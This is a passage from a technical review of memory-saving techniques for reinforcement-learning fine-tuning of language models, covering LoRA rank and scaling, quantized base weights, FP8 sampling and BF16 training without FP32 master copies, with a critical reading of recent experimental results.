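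Raising either the learning rate or the scaling factor $\alpha$ can make an adapter learn faster. In GRPO runs on models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) found that a higher learning rate often lowered performance, while a larger $\alpha$ gave the best overall results. If Adam's $\delta$ is negligible, multiplying $\alpha$ by ten is equivalent to multiplying only $B$'s learning rate by ten, whereas multiplying the ordinary learning rate by ten also speeds up $A$.

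### Why comparisons of ranks can mislead

The scaling factor also complicates any test of how much rank matters. Since Adam's first update moves every entry of $B$ by $\eta$, each of the $r$ columns of $B$ contributes the same amount on average to the change in $W$. The average first change is therefore proportional to $r$ times the scaling factor, which gives three different results for three common rules:

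| Scaling factor | Average first change at rank 64, relative to rank 1 |
|---|---|
| $\alpha/r$ with the same $\alpha$ at all ranks | 1 |
| $\alpha/\sqrt{r}$ with the same $\alpha$ at all ranks (rsLoRA) | 8 |
| $\alpha/r$ with $\alpha$ proportional to $r$ | 64 |

Under the second and third rules, a high-rank adapter has more parameters and also takes larger steps. kalomaze chose rsLoRA because gradients shrink at higher ranks under the first rule. But Adam largely cancels the overall size of a gradient, so keeping gradients the same size across ranks makes the steps larger at higher ranks.

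Differences in step size may complicate kalomaze's results, which are otherwise an informative independent test. On an easy task, sorting names over several turns, full training was slightly ahead of LoRA, and rank 1 was enough to learn the task. When the task was to reorder shuffled sentences, ranks 1 and 4 clearly lagged behind ranks 16 and 64 over 100 steps, though the reward at rank 1 was still rising at the end. The gaps between ranks were even larger on long mathematics problems. If the runs used Adam, as is usual, rank 64 started with average steps eight times as large as rank 1, so smaller steps may partly explain the slower learning at low rank.

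Two other reproductions agree with the original. In Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide for TRL users, a rank-1 adapter on a 3-billion-parameter model matched the training reward of full training over 500 steps, with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ for the adapter and $10^{-6}$ for full training. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* reports that LoRA can match full training in both supervised and reinforcement learning when there is little data, and again finds that LoRA's best learning rate is about ten times that of full training.

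Hugging Face's guide also advises keeping the effective batch below 32, because LoRA tolerates large batches less well. The evidence comes from supervised training on 10,000 examples. In GRPO, 32 responses would be only four groups of eight, so the harm from noisier gradients could outweigh the benefit of a smaller batch.

### Results that don't fit

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, compared more than 12 kinds of adapters. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify.) The main test trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for 1,024 steps and measured accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems. The published averages don't equal the plain mean of the six listed accuracies, so the table gives both:

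| Method | Published average | Mean of the six accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.5 | 36.6 |
| Standard LoRA | 42.5 | 36.6 |
| Full training | 44.9 | 38.8 |
| DoRA | 46.6 | 40.6 |
| PiSSA | 0.2 | 0.1 |

DoRA trains the length of each column of the weight matrix $W$ separately from its direction. PiSSA initializes the adapter with the directions in which $W$ acts most strongly instead of random numbers. PiSSA's collapse is too large for averaging to explain. Yin and colleagues attribute it to reinforcement learning mostly changing weights in other directions.

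The smaller gap between LoRA and full training is harder to interpret. Both used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, which was suboptimal for at least one of them if the tenfold rule holds. The set-up also matches the conditions for the DeepSpeed bug that Limozin and colleagues described: ZeRO stage 2, an optimizer offloaded to the CPU, and eight accumulation steps. If the installed version had the bug, every method in the table learned from only an eighth of each batch, and the extra noise may have affected some methods more than others.

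Khan and colleagues, who had one GPU for 24 hours, report results that seem to contradict the idea that rank 1 is enough. They tried ranks 8, 64 and 256. Training mostly stagnated at rank 8, while rank 256 clearly raised the training reward of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and DeepScaleR. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen3-0.6B became unstable or collapsed at high rank. Khan and colleagues suggest that noisy updates damage models already heavily trained in mathematics. But with fewer than 300 updates, a learning rate that was too low would also make rank 8 look inadequate, and they had no full-training run for comparison.

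Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct improved during training on MATH500, a standard set of mathematics problems, but in their final evaluation its nine scores on three competitions were all within 0.1 points of the original model's. The same is true of Llama-3.2-1B. This is surprising because changed weights would normally change at least some sampled answers. The evaluation may have loaded these two models without their adapters, which would be an easy mistake to make.

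In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) found a much more abrupt failure at high rank. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on the 5,399 hardest DeepMath problems. Accuracy was between 76% and 79% for ranks 1 to 32, 73.1% at rank 64, 4.7% at rank 128 and 2.3% at rank 256. Larger batches didn't prevent the collapse, but they also meant fewer updates, because each run made one pass through the data. With batches of 128 or 256 responses, rank 64 also collapsed in both seeds they tried.

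Thinking Machines Lab had seen no such collapse with the same model family and a related dataset. Both teams used $\alpha/r$ with $\alpha=32$, so larger first steps at high rank can't explain the collapse. Kazakov and Javat used the same protocol for all ranks, with eight prompts per update, while Thinking Machines Lab selected the best learning rate for each rank. In Kazakov and Javat's set-up, a constant learning rate made every method collapse, including full training, so they used one that fell during the run. This suggests that their runs were close to unstable in general. The collapsed adapters had concentrated their changes in a few directions, but this could be a cause or a result of the collapse.

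Given these results, it is unsafe to assume that a high rank brings LoRA closer to full training. Sweeping over learning rates at one modest rank takes less compute and addresses the more common error, a poorly chosen learning rate.

### Equal reward, different models

Two models can earn the same reward but differ in what else they have learned or lost. *When Gradient Importance Lies* (Sawant, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K for 1,000 steps and found that four ways of assigning ranks to layers gave nearly the same training reward but different test scores. A uniform rank of 32 scored 74.5%. Giving higher ranks to layers with larger gradients scored 70.0% with the same number of parameters, and shuffling those ranks among the layers scored 67.5%.

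The 4.5-point loss is nine of the 200 test problems, in one run of each kind, so it may be chance. Sawant's explanation also has a weakness. He reports that layers with higher rank received a larger share of the gradient, and he interprets this as a feedback loop in which rank creates apparent importance. But he kept $\alpha/r$ the same for every layer, and under that rule the size of $B$'s gradient grows with the square root of the rank because $B$ has more columns. When he halved one layer's rank, this effect alone should have reduced its share of the gradient from 3.93% to about 2.8%, and the measured share was 2.85%. He tries to rule this out by comparing matrices of equal size, but their adapters still had different ranks. Under Adam, a layer with rank 40 also took first steps that were on average twice as large as those of a layer with rank 20, so the experiment changed the layers'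 effective learning rates too.

Drift from the starting model measures hidden differences more directly. Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, measured it as KL divergence, the quantity that GRPO's penalty term estimates. They trained three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on GSM8K for 300 steps. Drift was about ten times as large at ranks 64 and above as at ranks up to 16. Accuracy changed little with rank, so a test score can't show how far training has moved the model. Without the penalty, Qwen2.5-3B scored between 75.6% and 77.6% on GSM8K at every rank from 4 to 128.

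They also derive an upper bound on the drift for a single layer with plain gradient descent. For a matrix with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, rank enters the bound through

$$\left(2\sqrt{r}+\sqrt{d}+\sqrt{k}\right)^2$$

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the upper bound on drift grows by only 30% between ranks 4 and 128, and a higher bound doesn't prove that actual drift increases. If $\alpha$ rose with the rank, the scaling rule could account for part of the measured increase.

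Rottman and colleagues compared rank-16 LoRA with full training on their smallest model, Gemma-3-1B. Full training drifted at least ten times as far. Without a penalty, its reward fell to zero, while LoRA's reward was nearly the same with and without one. They conclude that low rank itself restrains the policy. But both methods used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$, five times the rate DeepSeek used for full training. If LoRA needs a rate ten times higher to learn equally fast, a shared rate gives full training much larger effective steps. Comparing runs that had reached the same reward would be fairer.

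Khan and colleagues observed a similar pattern in entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next tokens. Entropy changed up to three times as much at rank 256 as at rank 8.

Less drift may mean less forgetting, but the evidence comes mainly from supervised training. Alderete and colleagues describe an experiment by Shuttleworth and others in which LoRA nearly matched the accuracy of full training on six classification tasks. However, the adapters also added strong new directions to the weight matrices, nearly perpendicular to the original ones, and these directions caused forgetting that damaged the model's other abilities.

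*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) argues that training with adapters can make a model refuse harmful requests while preserving its general abilities better than full training does. Its comparison covers supervised training on refusals and direct preference optimization, neither of which samples new responses during training. The GRPO comparisons here mostly measure performance on mathematics, so they don't show whether a model that reaches the same reward with an adapter also refuses the same requests or retains the same facts as a fully trained one.

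### Recovering the reference model exactly

LoRA removes the need for a separate 14 GB reference model, because the original weights $W$ are still in memory. This saving is exact, since skipping the $BA$ term leaves only $W$, which is the reference model. *Efficient RLHF* (2023), which introduced the Hydra-RLHF methods, calls this Dynamic LoRA.

The saving is larger in PPO, which also uses a reward model and a critic, the network that predicts rewards. Ordinary LoRA-PPO holds four full models: the policy, its reference, the critic and the reward model. Dynamic LoRA holds only two, because switching off the adapters turns the policy back into the reference and the critic back into the reward model. *Efficient RLHF* reports about 20% less memory with equivalent performance. If each model had 7 billion parameters, the frozen BF16 weights would shrink from 56 GB to 28 GB.

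Hydra-PPO puts the policy and the critic on one shared base model, with a separate adapter for each. This changes the computation as well as saving memory, because the shared model first has to be trained both to write text and to predict rewards. A version with a single shared adapter saved a little more memory but performed worse.

Switching the adapter off recovers the reference model exactly only if training has changed no other weights. By default, prime-rl, the training library that kalomaze used, also trains the normalization layers and the output layer in full, so switching the adapter off would leave a mixture of old and new weights. If a run continues from an earlier adapter and the reference should be the model after the first run, removing the whole adapter restores the model from before that run instead.

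Some programs merge the adapter into $W$ for faster generation and subtract it afterwards, but rounding in BF16 can leave the weights slightly different from the originals. Keeping an untouched copy of $W$ avoids this but uses the 14 GB that switching is meant to save. Merging can also create a training-inference mismatch, because the sampling engine may lose a small adapter change when it rounds the merged weight, while the training engine still applies that change in a separate calculation.

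Even exact switching takes time, because the model has to process every response again without the adapter. Based on the running times Rottman and colleagues list, dropping the penalty and this extra pass shortened training by 5% to 11% on average, depending on the model. Without the penalty, which TRL omits by default, training needs no reference model, so switching saves no memory.

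## Quantized model weights

With rank-32 adapters, the frozen BF16 weights take up 14 of the remaining 15.3 GB. Quantization shrinks them by storing each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. It can also shrink the separate copy of the weights that the sampling engine uses.

### Scale, round, store, restore

Four bits can distinguish only 16 values. The software therefore stores each weight as a small code and keeps one scale for each block of neighboring weights. A simple version uses the whole numbers from −7 to 7 as codes:

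$$s=\frac{\max|w|}{7},\qquad q=\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{s}\right),\qquad \hat w=s\,q$$

A quantized model stores the scale $s$ and the codes $q$, and calculates the restored weights $\hat w$ when it needs them. For example, if the largest absolute value in a block of four weights is 0.070, the scale is $s = 0.070/7 = 0.01$.

| Original weight | Divided by the scale | Stored code | Restored weight |
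|---|---|---|---|
| 0.021 | 2.1 | 2 | 0.02 |
| −0.070 | −7.0 | −7 | −0.07 |
| 0.004 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.033 | 3.3 | 3 | 0.03 |

The possible values are 0.01 apart, about 80 times the spacing of BF16 numbers near 0.02. If the second weight were −0.70, the scale would be 0.1 and the other three weights would become zero. Small blocks limit how many weights such an outlier can affect, but each block needs its own scale.

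NVFP4, a format from NVIDIA, stores each weight in 4 bits and adds an 8-bit scale for every block of 16 weights, for a total of 4.5 bits per weight. MXFP4 uses blocks of 32 and needs 4.25 bits. Whole models shrink by less than these bit counts imply because some layers usually stay in 16 bits. For example, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model shrinks from 15.2 GB to 5.9 GB in NVFP4.

### A frozen base or a copy for sampling

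Quantizing a frozen base under trained adapters changes the model that the run starts from. If $\hat W$ is the restored matrix, the layer uses

$$W'=\hat W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Because $B$ starts at zero, the first responses come from a policy with weights $\hat W$ instead of $W$. The gradients differ too, because the training engine computes them at $W'$ and passes the error signal back through $\hat W$. The method is therefore approximate, even compared with 16-bit LoRA.

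The approximation comes entirely from changing the starting model. If $\hat W$ were the intended base model, storing it in 4 bits would be exact, because the software restores the same numbers before every multiplication.

Quantizing only the sampling engine's copy of the weights leaves the trained weights and the starting model unchanged. The trainer still computes gradients in BF16, but the responses come from the quantized policy, so the data is off-policy. The software also has to quantize the weights again after every update.

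### QLoRA

Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues introduced the frozen 4-bit base model in *QLoRA* (2023). Their format, NF4, places its 16 values so that normally distributed weights would use each one equally often, which puts the values closer together near zero. Each block of 64 weights shares a 32-bit scale, which adds half a bit per weight. Double quantization stores these scales in 8 bits, which reduces this to about 0.13 bits. Seven billion weights then take about 3.6 GB.

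During training, the software restores weights to 16 bits for each multiplication and passes gradients through them to the 16-bit adapters. Dettmers and colleagues report fine-tuning a model with 65 billion parameters on one 48 GB GPU with the same task performance as 16-bit fine-tuning. That evidence comes from supervised training, in which rounding doesn't affect the training texts.

In *The Impact of Quantization on Large Reasoning Model Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested QLoRA with GRPO. They trained four Qwen3 base models on 10,000 mathematics problems and measured the mean reward on five test sets. A correct answer earned 1 point, and correct formatting earned 0.1. The table also shows the results of training all the weights at full precision and then converting them to NF4.

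| Model size | Before training | Full GRPO | Full GRPO, then 4-bit | QLoRA with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.164 | 0.307 | 0.223 | 0.240 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.212 | 0.418 | 0.369 | 0.382 |
| 4 billion | 0.451 | 0.555 | 0.527 | 0.554 |
| 8 billion | 0.473 | 0.594 | 0.581 | 0.556 |

QLoRA matched full training at one size and trailed it at the other three. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap comes from quantization, because there was no 16-bit LoRA run. QLoRA used rank-8 adapters and a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, a hundred times the rate for full training. Kumar and colleagues say the model needed this rate to learn despite the quantization noise, but LoRA usually needs a higher rate than full training even without quantization.

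The last two columns are the relevant comparison for someone who plans to use the final model in 4 bits, and QLoRA does better at three of the four sizes. *QATFactory* (2026) found a similar advantage with NVFP4. Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 52.1% on five mathematics tests after BF16 training, and 48.1% when it was then converted to 4 bits. When the training accounted for the rounding, the 4-bit model scored 50.8%.

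### Can rounding noise help exploration?

*QeRL*, published in October 2025 by researchers at NVIDIA and three universities, reports that a 4-bit base can outperform a 16-bit one in reinforcement learning because rounding errors flatten the model's distribution over next tokens. This raises the distribution's entropy, so the model tries a wider range of answers.

Suppose a model chooses a correct but unusual solution 10% of the time. A group of eight responses then has a 57% chance of containing it. If quantization noise raises the 10% to 20%, that chance rises to 83%, and GRPO more often has a correct response to reinforce. But noise can also make wrong tokens more likely. Before training, converting Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to NVFP4 lowered its GSM8K score from 76.3% to 73.4%.

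Rounding errors are also fixed for the whole run, so *QeRL* adds random noise that changes over time. A normalization layer multiplies each input channel $j$ by a learned factor $w_j$. *QeRL* replaces this factor with $w_j+z_j$, where $z_j$ is random with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. This has the same effect as multiplying every weight applied to that channel by $1+z_j/w_j$, and needs no extra matrix in memory. On GSM8K, the first of ten stages has no added noise, then $\sigma$ starts at 0.01 in the second stage and falls by about 28% per stage. The published algorithm applies the noise during sampling, so the responses come from a slightly different policy than the one being updated.

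The experiments used Qwen2.5 Instruct models with rank-32 adapters. Models with 3 and 7 billion parameters were trained on GSM8K using GRPO with eight responses per problem. Models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters were trained on the harder BigMath set using DAPO with 16 responses per problem. The BigMath rows give average scores on four tests: MATH500, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, another school competition.

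| Training set and model | 16-bit LoRA | NVFP4 LoRA | NVFP4 LoRA with added noise | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 3 billion | 76.1 | 83.3 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| GSM8K, 7 billion | 88.1 | 88.5 | 90.8 | 91.2 |
| BigMath, 7 billion | 35.7 | 37.0 | 36.4 | 37.3 |
| BigMath, 14 billion | 40.2 | 40.5 | 42.0 | 43.3 |
| BigMath, 32 billion | 42.2 | 41.4 | 45.6 | 46.2 |

Rounding alone gave a large gain in only one row, and at 32 billion parameters it was slightly worse than 16-bit LoRA. With added noise, the 4-bit runs were ahead in every row. On BigMath, however, much of the lead comes from small tests, such as AMC 2023 with 40 problems and the AIME exams with 30 each. On the 500-problem MATH500, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 83.3% with NVFP4 and noise and 83.6% with 16-bit LoRA.

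Results for other 4-bit formats don't fit well with the explanation that rounding noise improves exploration. On GSM8K, NF4 matched 16-bit LoRA at 3 billion parameters (76.1%) and scored lower at 7 billion (85.0% against 88.1%). MXFP4 scored lower at both sizes. If noise were enough, both formats should have helped too, since NF4 damaged the untrained models more than NVFP4 did. The kind of rounding error may matter, but *QeRL* doesn't isolate its effect.

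The learning rates also differed, at $10^{-5}$ for the 4-bit runs and $5\times10^{-6}$ for 16-bit LoRA. *QeRL* explains that 16-bit LoRA collapsed late in training at higher rates. When both used $5\times10^{-6}$, the 4-bit run was only marginally ahead. At $3\times10^{-5}$, the 4-bit run stayed stable while 16-bit training often collapsed. This suggests that NVFP4 allows a wider range of learning rates in that set-up, which is a different benefit from better exploration.

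In *QeRL*'s main comparisons, only the NVFP4 runs get added noise. A direct test would add the same noise to 16-bit LoRA in one run and, in another, raise the 16-bit model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the 4-bit model's. If either run performed as well as the 4-bit model, the 4-bit format itself would not be the cause of that model's advantage.

Higher entropy can also be harmful. *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) found that 8-bit errors distorted the probability ratios in the objective. Clipping then removed too many tokens from the update, and entropy surged, which damaged training. Adjusting the clipping limits to match a BF16 reference stopped the surges and restored BF16-level performance.

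### A parity result that leaves the question open

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compared NF4 and BF16 bases for a model with 32 billion parameters. Both runs trained rank-64 adapters for 100 GRPO steps. The results were close on five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | NF4 base | BF16 base |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO mathematics problems | 17.3% | 15.8% |
| GSM8K | 91.7% | 92.1% |
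| MATH-500 | 77.0% | 78.6% |
| AIME 2024, most probable token | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| AIME 2024, with extended reasoning | 52.5% | 50.0% |

The last row averages four seeds, which appear to be repeated evaluations of the same trained models, so they don't measure how much training runs vary. The 2.5-point difference is three correct answers out of 120 attempts. Both models had also improved little from the original 47.5%, so their scores would be similar whether or not quantization affects learning.

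Verma says the result upholds *QeRL*'s parity claim, but *QeRL*'s central claim is that its 4-bit method beats 16-bit LoRA. Equal scores don't support that claim, but they don't refute it either, because Verma used NF4 without added noise, and *QeRL*'s own NF4 runs had no advantage. Verma's run was also short, and in *QeRL*'s BigMath experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, the reward began to rise rapidly only after about 200 steps. Verma's result suggests that a 4-bit base doesn't dramatically reduce performance at this size, which is useful to anyone who can't fit the 64 GB of BF16 weights in memory.

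### When the GPU expands the weights again

Verma had planned to use NVFP4, but the vLLM kernel for it supported only Blackwell, NVIDIA's newer GPU generation. On an H100, the software converted the 4-bit weights to BF16 while loading them. They then took up 64 GB instead of the roughly 18 GB that 32 billion weights need at 4.5 bits each. (Verma expected about 5 GB, which is impossible, since even 4 bits per weight come to 16 GB.) The conversion eliminated the memory saving but left the 4-bit rounding errors in the weights.

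Verma switched to NF4, but the output files kept "nvfp4" in their names, and some results had the wrong label until an audit. Checking GPU memory after loading the model, and again during sampling, is a more reliable test of the memory saving than reading the configuration.

*QeRL* ran NVFP4 on H100s with the Marlin kernel, which keeps the weights in 4 bits and converts them to higher precision only when multiplying. This made it possible to train a 32-billion-parameter model with GRPO on a single 80 GB GPU.

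Quantized weights save memory, but some formats slow training, which can force a shorter run. In *QeRL*'s tests on models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, NVFP4 made GRPO steps 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast as 16-bit LoRA. NF4 steps were only 0.7 to 0.9 times as fast as 16-bit LoRA, because the software has to look up each code in a table before multiplying.

According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), Blackwell GPUs multiply in FP4 only when both the weights and the activations are in 4 bits. Rounding the activations to 4 bits lowered the average score on three benchmarks by 0.74 points, while leaving them in 8 or 16 bits avoided this loss and saved the same amount of memory.

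### Which model the penalty refers to

Switching off the adapters gives the reference model for GRPO's optional penalty. With a 16-bit base, this reference is the original model, but with a quantized base it is the quantized model, so the penalty measures distance from a different policy.

Suppose the original model gives a token a probability of 0.5, and quantization lowers this to 0.4. The table gives the token's penalty $D$ from GRPO's formula.

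| Policy's probability | $D$ with the original model as reference | $D$ with the quantized model as reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, at the start | 0.027 | 0 |
| 0.5, after training | 0 | 0.023 |

The penalty pushes the policy to correct rounding errors when the reference is the original model, but discourages that correction when the reference is the quantized model. It can therefore push two runs in different directions even if they have the same $\beta$ and the same measured distance from their references.

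Reproducing a run that penalized distance from the original model requires the original weights. Keeping them on the GPU would take another 14 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model, more than quantization saved. The software can instead hold them in CPU memory and load them in parts to score each batch of finished responses. This is slower but keeps the intended penalty. If the goal is to stay close to a 4-bit model already in use, the quantized model is the right reference.

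*QeRL*'s algorithm uses the quantized policy as the reference policy. This didn't affect its reported results, because the runs had no KL penalty. TRL's default of $\beta=0$ also turns off the penalty, which avoids the problem.

### Sampling in 8 bits

*FP8-RL* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, January 2026) describes a system that quantizes the sampling engine's weights and activations to FP8. After every update, it rounds the trainer's BF16 weights in blocks of 128 × 128 and loads them into the sampling engine. The engine rounds activations as it computes them. The system quantizes the matrices in the attention and feed-forward layers, including any experts. It leaves the embeddings, the normalization layers and the output layer in higher precision, because errors in the output layer directly affect the token scores.

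For a model with 7 billion parameters, quantization shrinks the sampling copy from 14 GB to about 7 GB. The trainer still needs its full 112 GB unless other methods reduce its memory use.

The main test trained Qwen3-8B-Base with 16 responses per prompt, each up to 20,000 tokens long. The run made only one update per set of samples, so reuse of old responses added no further mismatch. Without a correction, 8-bit sampling noticeably lowered accuracy on AIME 2024. With truncated importance sampling, which caps each token's weight (here at $C=2$), accuracy and reward closely followed the BF16 run. The mismatch remained larger than in BF16 because the correction reweights the responses but doesn't remove the difference between the two engines.

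*EpiLoRA* (2026) gives a more precise estimate from repeated runs. Across nine pairs of runs with matched seeds, 8-bit sampling with truncated importance sampling scored an average of 0.3 points below BF16 on mathematics tests. The 95% interval is −2.6 to +1.9 points, so a large loss is unlikely, but a two-point loss remains possible.

8-bit sampling is less reliable with mixture-of-experts models. Qiu and colleagues first found that it matched BF16 on a 30-billion-parameter model, with the correction applied to both. They then ran another experiment with a larger batch and a different training engine. The mismatch grew and then spiked around step 700, and the run crashed despite the correction. They suspect that the sampling and training engines increasingly routed tokens to different experts. Keeping the router in BF16 reduced the mismatch in a separate 200-step test, but the run that crashed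 already had a BF16 router.

Using FP8 for training as well prevented the crash. The two engines' rounding then agreed more closely, and accuracy followed the BF16 run. But FP8 training also changes the gradients, so it gives up the main advantage of quantizing only the sampling copy. Training collapsed after about 500 steps when the same narrow-range FP8 format was used for both the forward and backward passes, because many gradients in the expert layers fell outside its range. It remained stable with a wider-range format for the backward pass. FP8 training gave no significant speedup in these tests.

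Qiu and colleagues also stored the key-value cache in FP8. This doubled its capacity, so the engine interrupted fewer responses for lack of space. Sampling became 38% faster with the 8-bit cache alone and 44% faster when weights, activations and attention were also 8-bit. With the correction, accuracy again followed that of the BF16 run.

By contrast, Verma reports that an 8-bit cache on a 14-billion-parameter model gave no gain in speed and an average divergence of 7.61 per token, far above his limit of 0.05. The two versions' probabilities therefore typically differed by a factor of about 2,000, which is hard to attribute to ordinary 8-bit rounding. Badly set scales or a fault in the comparison could produce a difference that large. Qiu and colleagues recalculated the cache's scales after every update, because scales that fit the old weights may not fit the new ones.

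## Sixteen-bit trained weights, compressed optimizer states and simpler optimizers

Sampling in 8 bits does not reduce the trainer's 112 GB. Three-quarters of that memory, 84 GB, holds Adam's FP32 master weights and its two running averages, $m$ (of the gradient) and $v$ (of its square). *Navigating LLM Valley* (Ranganath, 2026) surveys optimizers for language models, including several that store less than Adam. The table gives the total memory for weights, gradients and optimizer storage, with gradients in BF16.

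| What the trainer stores | Bytes per parameter | Total for 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Adam | 16 | 112 GB |
| Adam without master weights, averages in FP32 | 12 | 84 GB |
| Adam without master weights, averages in BF16 | 8 | 56 GB |
| FP32 master weights, 8-bit averages | about 10 | 70 GB |
| FP32 master weights, factored $v$, no $m$ (Adafactor) | about 8 | 56 GB |
| FP32 master weights, averages of projected gradients (GaLore, rank 128) | about 8.4 | 59 GB |
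| FP32 master weights, no averages (SGD) | 8 | 56 GB |

Every row after the first is approximate.

### Updates that round away

At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, a typical Adam update changes a weight by at most about 0.000001. Near 0.02, neighboring BF16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding to BF16 erases the update. If the BF16 weight is the only copy, even a thousand such updates in the same direction leave it unchanged. An FP32 copy accumulates the updates. After about 61 in the same direction, it passes the midpoint between two BF16 values, and the rounded weight moves to the next one.

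The spacing around a weight $w$ is between $|w|/256$ and $|w|/128$. Rounding therefore removes every update smaller than $|w|/512$ and some updates up to $|w|/256$. With updates of $10^{-6}$, only weights below about 0.0005 can move. Adam can take larger steps when a gradient suddenly grows, but with the usual constants they can't exceed 7.3 times the learning rate. That raises the limit on weight size to about 0.002. Most weights are much larger. The median size was 0.025 in a 1.5-billion-parameter model that Nazemi, Rybakov and colleagues (2026) examined in *Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding*.

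### Stochastic rounding

Stochastic rounding chooses between the two neighboring values at random. Let $w^-$ and $w^+$ be the BF16 numbers on either side of $w$, and $u$ the distance between them. Then

$$Q(w)=\begin{cases}w^+ & \text{with probability } p=\dfrac{w-w^-}{u}\\[1.5ex] w^- & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}$$

The average result is

$$\mathbb{E}[Q(w)]=p\,(w^-+u)+(1-p)\,w^-=w^-+p\,u=w$$

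so the method is unbiased. For the weight near 0.02, an update of 0.000001 has a probability of about 0.8% of moving the weight by 0.00012. The average movement is 0.000001, as it should be.

This rounding adds noise, and the amount depends on whether an FP32 copy exists. Without one, a thousand such updates produce about eight jumps, give or take three, so the total change averages 0.001 with a standard deviation of 0.00035. With an FP32 copy, the software rounds from an accurate value each time, so the error never exceeds one spacing.

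Unbiased weights don't guarantee unbiased outputs either. Suppose rounding turns a weight of 1 into 0 or 2 with equal probability. The average weight is still 1, but if the network squares it, the average output is 2 instead of 1. BF16 rounding errors are far smaller, but the method is still approximate.

Developers can apply stochastic rounding to BF16 weights and keep no FP32 copy, which saves 28 GB for a model with 7 billion parameters. They can also keep the FP32 copy and round stochastically when converting it to BF16. This saves no memory, but small updates can then affect the next responses sooner. Another way to replace the FP32 copy is to store each weight's rounding error in a second BF16 number and add it back at the next update. The error takes 2 bytes per weight instead of 4, so this saves 14 GB.

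### What happens without the FP32 copy

The most direct test in reinforcement learning is in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* by Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026). They trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO on GSM8K for 100 steps, each with 128 problems and 16 responses per problem. One set of runs kept FP32 master weights, and the other applied updates directly to BF16 weights. With the best learning rate for each, the two reached comparable peak training rewards. This supports dropping the FP32 copy when memory is short, although the comparison covers only training reward on one fairly easy task.

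The separate search for a learning rate is essential. With an FP32 copy, halving the rate roughly halves the progress of one step. With BF16 weights alone, it also roughly halves the number of weights that move, so the progress falls to about a quarter. Chen and colleagues express this as

$$\text{progress per step}\;\propto\;\eta\ \text{ (FP32 copy)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\propto\;\eta^2\ \text{ (BF16 only)}$$

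for the small learning rates of fine-tuning. In supervised training on programming problems, their method selected a learning rate eight times as high for BF16 as for FP32, and the two models then solved the same 64.0% of a test set.

Keeping the old learning rate can be costly. Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, trained vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. The training was supervised. Each comparison used the same learning rate for both kinds of storage and two or three seeds, with 500 attempts at the robot tasks per trained model:

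| Model and peak learning rate | Most trained weights in BF16 only | All trained weights in FP32 |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, $10^{-4}$ (default) | 59.3% | 69.5% |
| SmolVLA, $10^{-5}$ | 4.3% | 49.3% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, $2.5\times10^{-5}$ (default) | 89.0% | 97.7% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, $2.5\times10^{-6}$ | 5.1% | 80.9% |

The difference is largest at the lower learning rates, as the $\eta^2$ rule suggests. In SmolVLA runs with every trained weight in BF16, between 79% and 99% of the weights did not change after an update at $10^{-4}$, and at least 96% did not change at $10^{-5}$. The training loss still fell in these runs, so the problem was hard to detect from the loss. Singh did not test whether BF16 would do as well at a higher learning rate. The first gap shrank from 10.2 to 4.2 points when the robot revised its plan more often.

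It is also hard to tell from a configuration whether an FP32 copy is missing. Singh examined 12 programs for training such models and found that 9 had a default or documented recipe without the copy. Five of those trained low-rank adapters, whose small weights and high learning rates keep updates of normal size from being lost to rounding. SmolVLA accepts a setting that requests FP32 but ignores it, and two guides in the same library describe BF16-only storage as mixed precision. Users can avoid relying on such labels by printing the number format of the trained weights while the program runs. They can also count how many weights change in one update.

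A developer who adds an FP32 copy of the weights to fix this problem should also recheck the learning rate, because updates that were previously lost to rounding now take effect and make each step larger. Singh cites two single-seed reports on reinforcement learning for robots in which training collapsed after this change when the learning rate was left the same.

### Lost updates when the FP32 copy exists

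The copy prevents updates from being lost permanently, but the model still computes with rounded weights. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) trained five models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters with GRPO at a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$ and measured how many BF16 weights each update changed. About 99% of the weights stayed the same after an update, although about 99% of the gradients were nonzero.

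Miahi and Belilovsky use this to save network traffic. The trainer sends only the changed BF16 weights to the sampling engine, which cuts the data sent by more than a factor of 100. The engine ends up with the same bits as if it had received the whole model, so the saving is exact.

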